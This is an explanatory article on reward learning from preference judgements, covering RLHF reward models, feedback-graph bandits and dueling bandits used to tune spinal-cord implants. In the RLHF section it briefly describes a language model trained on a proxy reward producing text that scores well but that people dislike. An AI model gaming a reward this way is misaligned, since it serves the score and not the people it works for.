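# Reward learning when one preference rating informs several responses

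## How a judgement of one response carries information about others

Reward learning is a way of training an AI system when nobody can write its goal as a formula. People, or other AI systems standing in for them, judge what the system produces. A learning program turns the judgements into a score, and the developer trains the system to score highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT.

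Judgements cost money, and even a short question has a practically endless number of possible responses. So almost every score a language model receives in training is for a response that nobody has rated, and is based on people's judgements of other responses. How much a judgement of one response should count for another depends on the overlap structure, which is the pattern of which responses a judgement informs and how strongly. Sometimes the developer knows this pattern in advance, but often they have to infer it from the data, and the inference can be wrong.

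### From judgements to a trained model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic RLHF recipe in three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. The developer then collects preference judgements and uses them to train a reward model, a second model that gives each response a number. Finally, the language model writes new responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of text more likely. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 in the last step. RLHF is now one part of longer recipes that include other stages, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

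The judgements are mostly comparisons. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes five- and eight-point scales on which a rater marks how much better one response is than another. Developers usually discard the degree of preference before training and keep only which response was preferred. They label that response "chosen", which means only that the rater preferred it to the alternatives shown, all of which may be wrong.

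To get from winners and losers to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a one-point lead, the higher-scoring response is preferred about 73% of the time, and with a three-point lead, about 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

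Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the observed choices come out as probable as possible. For each comparison the training program computes a loss, a penalty that it tries to make small:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response already scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and cautions that the score is a proxy fitted to comparisons, not an absolute measurement.

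The usual reward model is a language model with a small linear layer on top. The layer takes the final hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes the prompt and the response together, and reduces it to a single score. *RRC* (2026) contrasts this "discriminative" type with a "generative" type, which writes its assessment in words.

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the language model to maximise

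average reward − β × (distance from the starting model).

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the developer sets β to control how much difference to allow. The penalty is needed because the score is only a proxy for what people like. A language model trained to maximise the score without restriction will produce text that scores well but that people would not like. Raters have not seen any of this text, so everything in this last step depends on how their judgements of the responses they did see generalise to new ones.

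### The routes by which a judgement spreads

The simplest case is a judgement that compares several responses. A rater who ranks four responses shows which one they prefer in each of the six possible pairs. In some other problems, choosing one option also reveals the ratings of a fixed set of others. Researchers represent this pattern as a "feedback graph".

For language models, most of the spreading happens through shared features. Write h(y) for the hidden state of response y and w for the weights of the linear layer, so that r(y) = w · h(y). Suppose that the reward model gave probability p to the choice that the rater then made. One training step of size η on that comparison changes w, and thereby changes the score of any other response z by

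η × (1 − p) × h(z) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)).

The score of z changes even though nobody rated z. It rises if z has more in common with the winner than with the loser, falls if the reverse is true, and stays the same if z resembles both equally. Scores barely change if the model already gave the verdict a high probability (p near 1). In practice, training also adjusts the layers underneath, which changes h itself, but the formula captures the main effect.

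Shared text is one source of shared features. Two drafts with the same first paragraph have some of the same merits and faults, and so do two answers late in a conversation whose earlier turns are identical. A response's opening also tends to drive the preference more than it should. Lambert lists this "prefix bias" among the known flaws of preference data.

A preference for one response over another doesn't show which feature decided it. If the preferred response was both more accurate and longer, the reward model credits both accuracy and length, so it also raises the scores of other responses that are long but inaccurate. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are easier to give than ratings but convey relatively little information each, so reward models trained on them are prone to "causal confusion", or attributing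 the reward to the wrong feature. More comparisons help only if they include cases where accuracy and length don't go together.

Tastes can also link responses that look nothing alike. If mostly the same people like responses A and B, a person's rating of A is evidence about what they will think of B.

### Written comments

A rater can name the fault in a written comment, which a bare choice doesn't allow. The comment "This answer invents its sources" applies to every response that invents its sources, however different the rest of the text, and carries no judgement of length or tone.

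A reward model can pick the right response for the wrong reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often generative reward models do this. In one example, a model compared two accounts of the French Revolution and correctly picked the first for its better structure, but called both factually correct. The human critic had objected to historical errors in the second. Rewarding structure would affect other responses very differently from rewarding accuracy. On a public set of human preferences with comments, the reasons were mismatched in 26% of the correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% of those from a small specialised reward model. These are 2025 models, and the grader was also an AI system. In a hand check of only 49 samples, this grader was right in 80% to 94% of cases, depending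 on the grading method. The percentages are therefore imprecise, but grading error of that size probably doesn't account for all the mismatches.

Wang and colleagues then rewarded two small models for matching both the human verdict and the core points of the human critique. After about 70 training steps, these models began to outperform versions trained on verdicts alone. Because human critiques are expensive, the team also trained an auxiliary model on the examples that had them and used it to grade critiques where no human had written one. They report that this worked about as well as having human critiques for every example. This is a second way for information to spread between responses, since human comments on some pairs improve the training signal on pairs without comments.

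*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) gives a theoretical measure of the possible gain. This measure, the "transfer eluder dimension", is the length of the longest run of attempts in which the reward of each new attempt is still uncertain after feedback on all the earlier ones. A small value means that each comment reveals a lot about attempts not yet made. For a hidden solution of five steps with ten candidates for each step, the dimension is on the order of 100,000 if the learner hears only whether the whole solution is right or wrong. It falls to about 50 if the feedback points out the first wrong step, and to about 5 if the feedback also corrects that step. Xu and colleagues also prove that, by this measure, comments are never harder to learn from than rewards, provided that they distinguish whatever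 the rewards distinguish. The proofs assume a learner that can tell which explanations a comment rules out, and whether language models can do this reliably is an open question. The experiments cover two games, Battleship and Minesweeper.

### Three responses in numbers

For example, a developer has three responses, A, B and C, and before any rating treats each score as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A and B give the same advice in different words, so the developer assumes their scores correlate at 0.8. C is unrelated to both.

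Now a rater gives A a score of +1. Raters are noisy, and the developer puts the variance of the noise at 1. For any response j, the standard rule for normal distributions is

new mean = old mean + cov(j, A) / (var(A) + noise) × (rating − expected rating)

new variance = old variance − cov(j, A)² / (var(A) + noise).

Here cov is the covariance, which measures how much two uncertain scores move together. When both variances are 1, it equals the correlation. The denominator is 1 + 1 = 2, so A's mean moves to 1/2 and B's to 0.8/2 = 0.4, while C's stays at 0. Although nobody has rated B, its variance falls to 1 − 0.64/2 = 0.68.

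Suppose the rater had instead compared A with C and put A ahead by one point, again with noise of variance 1. The observed difference A − C has variance 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The estimate of A goes up by 1/3 and the estimate of C goes down by 1/3. The estimate of B goes up by 0.8/3, or 0.27, even though the rater did not compare B with anything.

| Response | Before: mean (variance) | After rating A at +1 | After placing A one point above C |
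|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (1) | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.33 (0.67) |
| B | 0 (1) | 0.40 (0.68) | 0.27 (0.79) |
| C | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | −0.33 (0.67) |

A Bradley-Terry comparison records which response won but not by how much, so the update has no exact formula and developers have to approximate it. A win for A over C still moves the three scores in the same directions.

Everything in B's row depends on the assumed correlation of 0.8. If the true correlation is 0, the rating of A contains no information about B, and the correct belief about B still has mean 0 and variance 1. The developer instead believes the mean is 0.4 and the variance is 0.68. The developer's average squared error on B would then be 1.32, of which 1 comes from B's own spread and 0.32 from a guess that varies with ratings unrelated to B. This is nearly twice the claimed 0.68, and worse than the error of 1 that comes from ignoring A's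 rating.

Further ratings of A make the developer's estimate of B's score worse. Once raters have judged A often enough to make its score certain, the developer's stated variance for B has dropped to 0.36, but the true average squared error has risen to 1.64. The developer's 95% interval then contains B's score only about 64% of the time.

The false confidence also affects what raters see next. Kaufmann and colleagues describe active learning, in which the learner chooses its own questions. A basic strategy is to ask about whatever the model is most uncertain of. After the first rating, the developer's variances are 0.50 for A, 0.68 for B and 1 for C, so this strategy would choose C next. But B is actually just as unknown as C, and only a rating of B could expose the mistake.

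The opposite mistake is milder here. A developer who assumes no correlation when the true value is 0.8 leaves B at mean 0 and variance 1 after A is rated. This wastes information but does not make the developer overconfident about B.

### Overlap given and overlap estimated

The developer may have had the correlation of 0.8 between A and B in advance. A ranking task fixes which responses the rater compares, so the developer can check beforehand whether two drafts share a first paragraph. In the linear model that Xu and colleagues use as their point of comparison, the reward is r(a) = φ(a) · θ, where φ(a) is a list of features that the designer knows and θ is a list of unknown weights. If the weights are independent with variance 1, the covariance of two scores is φ(a) · φ(b), and the correlation of 0.8 follows from the feature lists of A and B. This correlation can be wrong, since a designer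 can pick features that raters don't care about, but the assumption is explicit, so others can dispute it.

Otherwise the overlap has to be estimated. Some researchers ask people about it directly. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues includes "similarity queries", which show a person three items at a time and are used to learn a representation before any reward is learned. In a recommendation system, the learner may have to guess a description of the user, such as a liking for recent fantasy films, and that guess determines how a rating of one film affects the estimate for the next. An ordinary neural reward model also estimates the overlap. Training shapes its hidden states and so determines which responses share features, but no one writes the overlap down as a figure, such as 0.8, that a colleague could question.

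Some estimates of this kind will be wrong by chance, and the number of wrong ones grows with the number of pairs. Suppose twenty people each rate the same hundred responses, and there is no real correlation between any two responses. There are 4,950 pairs, and even if the ratings contain no noise, about 400 pairs will show a correlation stronger than 0.4, either positive or negative. A developer who treats these correlations as real will repeat the mistake about B about 400 times.

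## Ratings that reveal a known set of other ratings

In some problems, the way the feedback arises determines the overlap, so nobody has to estimate it. A baker who makes 50 loaves and sells out learns that 30 or 45 would also have sold out, but not whether 60 would have. The baker knows before choosing a number that the day's sales will reveal the result for every smaller number.

A feedback graph records this kind of knowledge. Each option is a node, and an arrow runs from option i to option j if choosing i reveals the rating of j. The baker's graph has an arrow from each number of loaves to itself and to every smaller number.

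Researchers study these graphs as part of the bandit problem, in which a computer program, called the learner, repeatedly chooses among options and learns their value only from the feedback its choices produce. In each of T rounds, it picks one of K options. Every option has a loss between 0 and 1 in that round, which for a rated response is one minus the rating. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single option. Many of the results below hold for any sequence of losses, even if an opponent who knows how the learner works picks the losses to make it do badly.

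Mannor and Shamir (2011), in *From Bandits to Experts*, introduced the model to connect two older problems. If every choice reveals all K losses, the best possible regret grows as √(T ln K). If a choice reveals only its own loss, as in the ordinary bandit problem, regret grows as √(KT), which is much larger when there are many options. Their main example was web advertising. If a user clicks on an ad for a holiday in Hawaii, that is evidence that the same user would have clicked on a similar ad, but the site learns little about an ad for something unrelated.

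Mannor and Shamir's better algorithm, ELP, has a regret that depends on the graph's independence number, α, which is the size of the largest set of options in which none reveals another. For graphs with one-way arrows, they could prove only a weaker bound, and they conjectured that the independence number was the wrong measure there. Three years later, Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, including Mannor and Shamir, showed in *Nonstochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Graph-Structured Feedback* (2014; journal version 2017) that it was the right measure for these graphs too, up to logarithmic factors.

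### Dividing by the probability of observation

The learner sees some losses more often than others. If it just added up the losses it saw, an option would look bad merely for being visible. The algorithm Exp3-SET, from the 2014 paper, corrects for this. It gives every option i a weight w(i), and each round has six steps:

1. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights to get a probability p(i).
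2. Pick an option at random with these probabilities.
3. Observe the loss of every option that the pick reveals.
4. For each option i, add up the probabilities of all the options with an arrow to i. The sum, q(i), is the probability of seeing i's loss in this round.
5. Estimate i's loss as the observed loss divided by q(i), or as 0 if the learner did not see it.
6. Multiply w(i) by e^(−η × estimate), where η sets the speed of learning.

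*Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) gives a general template with nearly the same steps that allows other choices of the probabilities and the estimate.

Suppose an option has a loss of 0.6 and the learner has a 25% chance of seeing that loss. The estimate is 0.6/0.25 = 2.4 when the learner sees the loss and 0 otherwise, so it averages to the true loss of 0.6. Its average square is 0.6²/0.25 = 1.44, compared with 0.36 if the learner always saw the loss. In general, the average square is the squared loss divided by q(i), the chance of seeing option i's loss, so the estimates vary widely for options whose losses the learner rarely sees.

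Alon and colleagues show how this variance enters the regret:

expected regret ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2) × (sum over rounds of the expected value of Q), where Q = sum over options of p(i)/q(i).

In the ordinary bandit problem, q(i) = p(i), so Q = K. If every choice reveals everything, every q(i) is 1 and Q = 1.

When all arrows run both ways, Q is at most α. To see why, let i be the option with the smallest q. The options that reveal i, including i itself, have a total probability of q(i). None of them has a smaller q than i, so together they add at most q(i)/q(i) = 1 to Q. We then remove these options and repeat with the rest. No two of the options chosen as i reveal each other, so there are at most α steps, each adding at most 1 to Q. With the best choice of η, the regret is then at most √(2 ln K × αT).

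No algorithm can do much better, because an opponent can take α options whose ratings don't reveal each other and make the problem as hard as an ordinary bandit problem with α options. Over a long enough run, any algorithm's regret on such a problem can be forced to at least a constant times √(αT).

When arrows run only one way, Q can be large even if the independence number is small. The baker's graph has an independence number of 1, because the larger of any two numbers reveals the smaller. But if there are 100 possible numbers and the learner's probabilities halve from each number to the next larger one, Q is 50.5, because the learner rarely bakes the large batches that reveal the most. Alon and colleagues solved this by adding a small probability of choosing from a set of options that together reveal all the others. For the baker, that means occasionally making the largest batch.

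### A hundred responses in five groups

Take 100 responses in five groups of 20, where rating any response reveals the ratings of the other 19 in its group and nothing about the other groups. A set in which no response reveals another can contain only one response from each group, so the independence number is 5. The bound √(2 ln K × αT) then gives these values for 10,000 rounds:

| What a rating reveals | Independence number | Bound on regret |
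|---|---|---|
| Only itself | 100 | 3,035 |
| Its group of 20 | 5 | 679 |
| All 100 ratings | 1 | 303 |

Grouping lowers the bound by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, and the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 20. To guarantee an average regret of 0.1 per round, the learner needs about 92,000 rounds without the groups and about 4,600 with them.

The overlap can also be irregular. Alon and colleagues analyse graphs in which each possible arrow between two options appears at random, with a new draw every round. If each arrow has a 10% chance of appearing, the bound for 100 options is about the same as for 10 options with no arrows between them.

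The theory requires the learner to see the actual ratings of the other responses in a group, but those responses needn't be equally good. If a developer assumes they are and copies each rating to the whole group, the learner doesn't see the actual ratings. Suppose the best group contains 19 responses with a loss of 0.5 and one with a loss of 0.2. Copying makes all 20 estimates identical, so the learner can't identify the best response. Even if it settles on this group immediately, its loss exceeds that of the best response by an average of 0.285 per round. Over a million rounds, the excess comes to 285,000, while the bound for a learner that ignores the groups is about 30,000.

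### When a choice does not reveal its own rating

In all of these examples, the learner at least sees the loss of the option it picked. Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015). One of their examples is apple tasting. A grower can taste an apple and discard it, which shows whether it was rotten, or ship it untasted and learn nothing. The grower loses by discarding a good apple or shipping a rotten one.

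They proved that every feedback graph belongs to one of three classes. The regret rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Class | Condition | Best possible regret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly observable | Every option is revealed by itself or by all the others | √(αT) | Apple tasting |
| Weakly observable | Every option is revealed by something, but at least one fails the condition above | δ^(1/3) × T^(2/3) | One costly option reveals everything, and several others reveal nothing |
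| Unobservable | At least one option is never revealed | Proportional to T | A response that nobody can rate |

Here δ, the weak domination number, is the size of the smallest set of options that between them reveal all the weakly observable ones.

The rate of T^(2/3) arises because the learner has to incur regret to get information. Suppose the best option is better than its rivals by ε. To find it, the learner has to pick each of about δ informative options roughly 1/ε² times, and in the worst case each of these picks adds a fixed amount of regret. Exploring therefore adds about δ/ε² to the regret, while not exploring adds about εT. An opponent maximizes the regret by making the two equal, which happens at ε = (δ/T)^(1/3), and the regret is then δ^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Over a million rounds with δ = 1, this is about 10,000, compared with about 1,000 for a strongly observable graph with α = 1.

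Paid annotation can have this structure. If users never rate an assistant's answers, its ordinary answers reveal no ratings, so the developer has to pay raters to get any.

A small change can move a graph from one class to another. A learner that sees every loss except that of the option it chose does about as well as one that sees every loss. But if every option reveals all losses and the designer then deletes two arrows to the same option, one from itself and one from another option, the regret rate rises to T^(2/3). By the argument above, an opponent can then arrange the losses so that every option that still reveals this one has a high loss.

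The rate can also depend on when the learner sees the graph. If a weakly observable graph changes every round and the learner sees it only after choosing, K replaces δ in the rate, because the learner has to guess which option will be informative. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs* (Cohen, Hazan and Koren, 2016) studies learners who never see the full graph, a case that a later section covers. Recent work on weakly observable graphs, such as *Nearly Linear-Time Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Weakly Observable Graph Bandits* (2026), tries to reach the same T^(2/3) rate with less computation.

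### Side observations that are noisier than direct ones

A side observation is often less reliable than a direct rating. In *Online Learning with Gaussian Payoffs and Side Observations* (Wu, Szepesvári and György, 2015), choosing option i gives the learner a reading of every option j. Each reading is correct on average, and the learner knows its variance in advance, which depends on both i and j. If the variance is infinite, choosing i gives no information about j.

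A reading's weight is inversely proportional to its variance, so four side readings with variance 4 are worth one direct rating with variance 1. The regret from collecting a reading depends on which option the learner must choose to get it. Suppose A is the best option, B is worse by 0.1, and all readings have variance 1. In the long run, a learner that does well on every such problem needs at least about 2/0.1² = 200 readings of B for each unit of ln T. If the learner can only get a reading of B by choosing B, each reading adds 0.1 to the regret, and the total is at least about 20 ln T. If choosing A also reveals B's rating, the learner can collect those readings while choosing the best option, and this lower bound falls to zero.

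When every option gives some information about every other, the learner can always pick the option with the best average so far. Wu and colleagues point out that its regret then stays below a constant no matter how long it runs, although the constant can be large if the readings are poor.

Kocák, Neu and Valko (2016), in *Online learning with noisy side observations*, address essentially the same problem without assuming anything about how the losses arise. They give each arrow a weight s between 0 and 1, and the learner observes

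s × loss + (1 − s) × noise.

A weight s of 1 means a perfect observation, and 0 means pure noise. The obvious estimator divides the observation by the sum of p(j) × s over all the options j that could have produced it. This is correct on average, but weak observations make its variance so large that the researchers could not prove a useful bound. Discarding every observation with a weight below some threshold ε reduces the variance enough, but the best threshold is hard to compute. Their algorithm, Exp3-WIX, avoids the threshold by multiplying each observation by s and dividing by the sum of p(j) × s², so weak observations have little effect on the estimate.

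Its regret grows as √(α\*T), again up to logarithmic factors, where α\* is the "effective independence number":

α\* = the smallest value, over all thresholds ε, of α(ε)/ε².

Here α(ε) is the independence number of the graph after removing all arrows with weights below ε.

In the example of 100 responses in five groups, suppose the side observations within each group have a weight of 0.5. Keeping them gives 5/0.5² = 20, and discarding them gives 100, so α\* is 20. The bound now falls by a factor of about 2.2 instead of 4.5. At a weight of 0.2, keeping them would give 125, so α\* is 100 and the guarantee is no better than without side observations. The break-even weight is about 0.22, but Exp3-WIX may still benefit from side observations with lower weights. In the first round, when all responses are equally likely, its counterpart to Q is about 57 at a weight of 0.2, compared with 100 for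 an ordinary bandit.

The learner must use the right weights. Suppose the true weight is 0.25 and the learner uses 0.5. If almost all its data on a response comes from side observations, it will estimate that response's loss at half the true value. The response will look better than it is until the learner has picked it often enough for direct ratings to dominate.

Both models also assume that side observations are correct on average once rescaled, so enough of them would reveal the exact rating. The similar responses A and B in the previous section don't meet this condition, because no number of ratings of A would reveal B's exact score. A learner that treated ratings of A as noisy ratings of B would become certain of a wrong value. Similarity between responses is therefore usually not enough to justify an arrow in a feedback graph.

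### A different graph for every prompt

A language model's best response depends on the prompt, which changes each time. Bandit researchers call such information the context. In *Practical Contextual Bandits with Feedback Graphs*, Zhang, Vrousgou and colleagues (2023) consider a learner that sees both the context and the feedback graph before each choice. Both can change from round to round.

The SquareCB.G algorithm uses an ordinary regression program to predict the loss of every option in the current context. It turns the predictions into probabilities, uses those probabilities to pick an option at random, and trains the regression program on all the revealed losses. It assumes that the true average losses follow one of the functions the program can represent.

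The new part is how it sets the probabilities. For any probabilities p and any possible set of true losses, one can calculate

expected regret in this round − (γ/4) × expected squared prediction error, summed over the options that the choice reveals.

SquareCB.G picks the p that minimises the worst case of this quantity. The learner then either chooses well or, if it chooses badly, finds out that its predictions were wrong. A larger γ makes the learner exploit its current predictions more. Finding p is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves quickly.

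For some graphs, there is a simple formula for the probability of picking each option. Suppose each option reveals all the others but not itself. The learner then only needs to pick between the two options with the lowest predicted losses, because either one reveals all the rest. It picks the second-best with probability 1/(2 + γ × the gap between their predicted losses), which is about 8% when γ = 100 and the gap is 0.1.

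For strongly observable graphs, the regret grows as √(αT × R), up to logarithmic factors, where R is the regression program's total excess squared error. If the program chooses from a finite list of functions, R can be as small as the logarithm of the number of functions.

Zhang and colleagues tested SquareCB.G on RCV1, a collection of news stories sorted by topic. It did best when each choice revealed all the losses and worst when each choice revealed only its own. Much of that gap disappeared when each choice revealed every loss except its own. They also compared it with SquareCB, an older algorithm that ignores the graph when choosing. For this they used random graphs, with a 75% chance of each possible arrow between two options. Both algorithms trained on all the revealed losses, so only their way of choosing differed. SquareCB.G did better, especially early on, when there was little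 data.

The third experiment simulated a stock-keeping problem like the baker's, with 101, 301 or 501 possible stock levels. SquareCB.G performed about equally well with all three, as the theory predicts for a graph whose independence number is always 1, while SquareCB got worse as the number grew. These experiments are good evidence that a learner should use the graph when it chooses as well as when it trains. But the researchers specified the graphs, and the revealed losses came from topic labels and simulated demand, so the results don't show how often human ratings come with a reliable graph.

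In a conversation, earlier responses also affect which situations come later. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback Graphs*, extended the model to such multi-step problems by drawing arrows between situation-action pairs. In one example, a robot arm moves objects into bins. The object's shape makes no difference until the hand is near it, so one movement reveals the result for every shape. With two-way arrows, the independence number replaces the total number of pairs in the main term of the regret bound. However, the learner may not yet know how to reach the most informative situation, and Dann and colleagues prove that this makes a small set of informative pairs much harder to exploit than in a bandit problem.

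### Results from 2026

Sometimes a rating gives information about other contexts as well as other options. Suppose a bidder in an auction knows what an item is worth to them and must choose a bid. If a bid of $10 wins, any higher bid would have won too. The bidder can also calculate what each of these bids would have earned if the item had been worth more or less to them. Researchers call this reuse across contexts cross-learning.

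Huang and Huang (2026), in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Cross-Learning Contextual Bandits with Graphical Feedback*, proved that a learner can benefit fully from both the feedback graph and cross-learning between contexts. With K options, M contexts, T rounds and a graph with independence number α, learning separately in each context gives a regret of about √(αMT), and cross-learning without the graph gives about √(KT). Their algorithm achieves √(αT), up to logarithmic factors. For 100 options, 50 contexts and an independence number of 5, that is about 7 times lower than learning separately and 4.5 times lower than cross-learning without the graph, ignoring those factors. The result requires a fixed, known, strongly observable graph and contexts drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Earlier work had shown that the same rate is impossible if an opponent chooses the contexts. Huang and Huang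 also checked their main theorem in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

Something similar could happen with rated responses if raters scored accuracy and brevity separately and the context was how much a given user cares about each. One pair of scores would then determine the response's overall rating for every user, which a single overall score would not do.

The rate √(αT) is for the worst case, but a learner should have less regret when one response nearly always gets a good rating. *Near-Optimal First-Order Regret for Bandits with Feedback Graphs* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm with a regret of about √(αL\*) + α on strongly observable graphs, where L\* is the total loss of the best option. If that option loses 100 points in 10,000 rounds and α is 5, this comes to about 27, compared with 224 for √(αT), ignoring constants and logarithms. Instead of α, the best earlier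 bound of this kind used the number of groups needed to divide up the options so that all members of a group reveal each other. That number can equal K even when α is 1, as it does in the baker's graph. The new algorithm gets the better bound by lowering the probability of picking options whose losses it rarely observes.

### Numerical ratings and comparisons

All these results assume that the learner observes numerical losses. Most preference data for language models consists of comparisons, which don't fit this setting directly. A rater's preference for A over B doesn't reveal either loss, so the learner has no observed loss to divide by the probability of observing it.

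None of these papers gives a version for pairwise comparisons. Zhang, Luo and colleagues' review of related work lists extensions to hidden graphs, random graphs, costs for switching between options, choices of several options at once, and contexts, but none to comparisons. The review is short, so this is only weak evidence that nobody has developed one. Most work on comparisons starts from a different model, the dueling bandit, in which the learner picks two options and sees only which one wins.

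## Choosing comparisons when similarity is known: dueling bandits and spinal-cord stimulation

Some people with paralysed legs can stand again while an implant sends electrical pulses to their lower spinal cord. The implant has 16 electrodes, and each must be set to positive, negative or off, which gives 3^16, or about 43 million, possible patterns. The best pattern differs greatly between patients, and even one patient's response to the same pattern varies from trial to trial.

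Sui, Yue and Burdick (2017), in *Correlational Dueling Bandits with Application to Clinical Treatment in Large Decision Spaces*, concluded that neither video nor recordings of muscle activity gave a consistent numerical measure of how well a patient stood. But clinicians could say fairly reliably which of two stimulation patterns had worked better if the patient tried both in the same session. That makes the search a dueling bandit problem, in which the learner incurs regret for both options it picks. The regret for each is the probability that the best option would beat it, minus one half. If the best option would beat the two picks 60% and 70% of the time, the round's regret is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

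Most dueling-bandit algorithms learn about an option only from its own duels, so their regret grows in proportion to the number of options. Clinical knowledge cut the 43 million patterns to between 1,000 and 10,000, but the patients had time for only a few hundred trials. An algorithm that treated the patterns as unrelated would have run out of trials before trying each pattern once.

### Crediting patterns that nobody tried

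Patterns that use nearby electrodes in similar ways produce similar electric fields. Sui and colleagues calculated each pattern's field and measured the similarity of two patterns by the correlation, r, between their fields. Identical patterns have r = 1 and unrelated ones have r = 0. Some pairs had negative correlations, which the algorithm ignores.

Their algorithm, CorrDuel, builds on an older one called Beat-the-Mean, which tracks each option's win rate against all the remaining options and repeatedly drops the worst. Sui, Zoghi and colleagues (2018) explain in *Advancements in Dueling Bandits* why this is safe when one option would beat each of the others more than half the time. That option never has the lowest true average win rate, and it remains the best whichever of the others drops out.

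CorrDuel repeats four steps:

1. Pick two of the remaining patterns, i and j, at random.
2. Have the patient try both, and have clinicians judge which was better.
3. Add part of a comparison, and part of a win, to the record of every remaining pattern that resembles both.
4. Drop the pattern with the lowest win rate if it trails the highest by more than the margin of error.

If i beats j, a third pattern k receives

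comparisons: (r(i,k) + r(j,k)) / (1 + r(i,j))

wins: that number × log r(j,k) / (log r(i,k) + log r(j,k)).

Suppose patterns i and j have a similarity of 0.3, and pattern k has a similarity of 0.8 to the winner and 0.2 to the loser. Pattern k receives 0.77 of a comparison and 0.68 of a win, although the patient never tried it. The winner and loser each get one comparison, and only the winner gets a win, as in the ordinary algorithm.

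This rule is a heuristic, and it gives some patterns too much credit. If two patterns are unrelated and a third has a similarity of 0.7 to each, a duel between the first two gives the third 1.4 comparisons and 0.7 wins. This breaks the paper's own condition that no pattern gets more than one comparison from a duel. Under the covariance rule for normal distributions, the duel gives no information about the third pattern, because that pattern is equally similar to the winner and the loser. CorrDuel narrows its margin of error as these credits accumulate, so it can drop a good pattern too early.

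Sui and colleagues analyze how many duels are needed to eliminate every pattern that loses to the best one by a margin of more than ε. They prove that if every two patterns have a similarity of at least μ, this number grows as 1/(με²), regardless of how many patterns there are. The proof assumes that the credits are correct on average. The condition on μ also rules out unrelated patterns, but some pairs of the patterns used clinically were negatively correlated, so the guarantee doesn't cover the clinical use.

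### Simulations and two patients

In the simulations, CorrDuel had 100 duels to search 2,500 options arranged in a 50-by-50 grid. The researchers drew the options' average scores from a distribution of smooth random surfaces, so neighbouring options had similar scores. Over 10,000 runs, CorrDuel's regret fell much faster than that of three algorithms that treat options as unrelated. A hundred duels can include at most 200 different options, so those three algorithms could not try most of the grid.

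The clinical test consisted of 414 comparisons with two patients. Both were at least a year past their injury and could not stand or step on their own, among other criteria listed in Sui's thesis, *Online Learning for the Control of Human Standing via Spinal Cord Stimulation* (2017). Each trial lasted about five minutes. CorrDuel chose the electrode pattern, and the team then searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths for the best way to deliver it.

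No one knew the best pattern, so the team could not calculate regret. Instead, they compared CorrDuel's final list of good patterns for a patient with the list physicians had found by hand. CorrDuel's list contained all the physicians' choices and at least one more pattern that performed well. Sui and colleagues conclude that the algorithm did no worse than specialists.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. There were only two patients, the comparisons came from clinicians' judgements, and a long list is more likely than a short one to contain somebody else's choices. The patients stood with their full weight on their legs, but earlier patients had done so under stimulation without the algorithm. The results also can't separate the contribution of the similarity measure from that of the clinicians, who had removed more than 99.9% of the patterns beforehand.

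Others have since used patients' comparisons to tune implants. *Epidural stimulation restores muscle synergies by modulating neural drives* describes the E-STAND trial, in which participants used one setting all day at home and reported in the evening whether they preferred it to the previous day's. The researchers used the answers to map each person's preferences over pulse frequency and width. A review, *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, likens the general approach to trying on glasses and warns that a patient's condition and needs change over time. Old comparisons can then mislead, even if the similarity measure works well.

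Researchers can skip the comparisons when a numerical measure exists. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) reports an experiment with a seated patient in which the goal was to activate particular muscles selectively. Electrodes on the skin can measure this, but it is a narrower goal than good standing. After 132 initial trials, the algorithm chose 441 of the next 504.

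### SelfSparring

The rule that credited an untried pattern with 1.4 comparisons shows the danger of inventing credits. A Gaussian process instead calculates credits from a stated covariance, extending the first section's three-response calculation to any number of options. Its kernel, k(a, b), gives the covariance between the scores of options a and b before any tests. For responses A and B in the first section, this was 0.8.

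After several tests, the estimate for an option b is

mean = k(b)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(b, b) − k(b)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(b).

Here y lists the results, k(b) lists the covariances between b and each tested option, K is the table of covariances among the tested options, σ² is the variance of the noise, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With a single result, these become the two formulas from the first section. With several results, K prevents double counting, so results from two nearly identical options count for less than results from two unrelated ones.

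Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms*, use this in an algorithm called KernelSelfSparring, a version of their more general SelfSparring. Each round has five steps:

1. Draw a random score for every option from the Gaussian process, so that similar options get similar scores.
2. Pick the option with the highest score in this draw.
3. Make a fresh draw for each further pick, so a duel needs two draws.
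4. Compare the picks.
5. Record a 1 for each win and a 0 for each loss, and update the Gaussian process.

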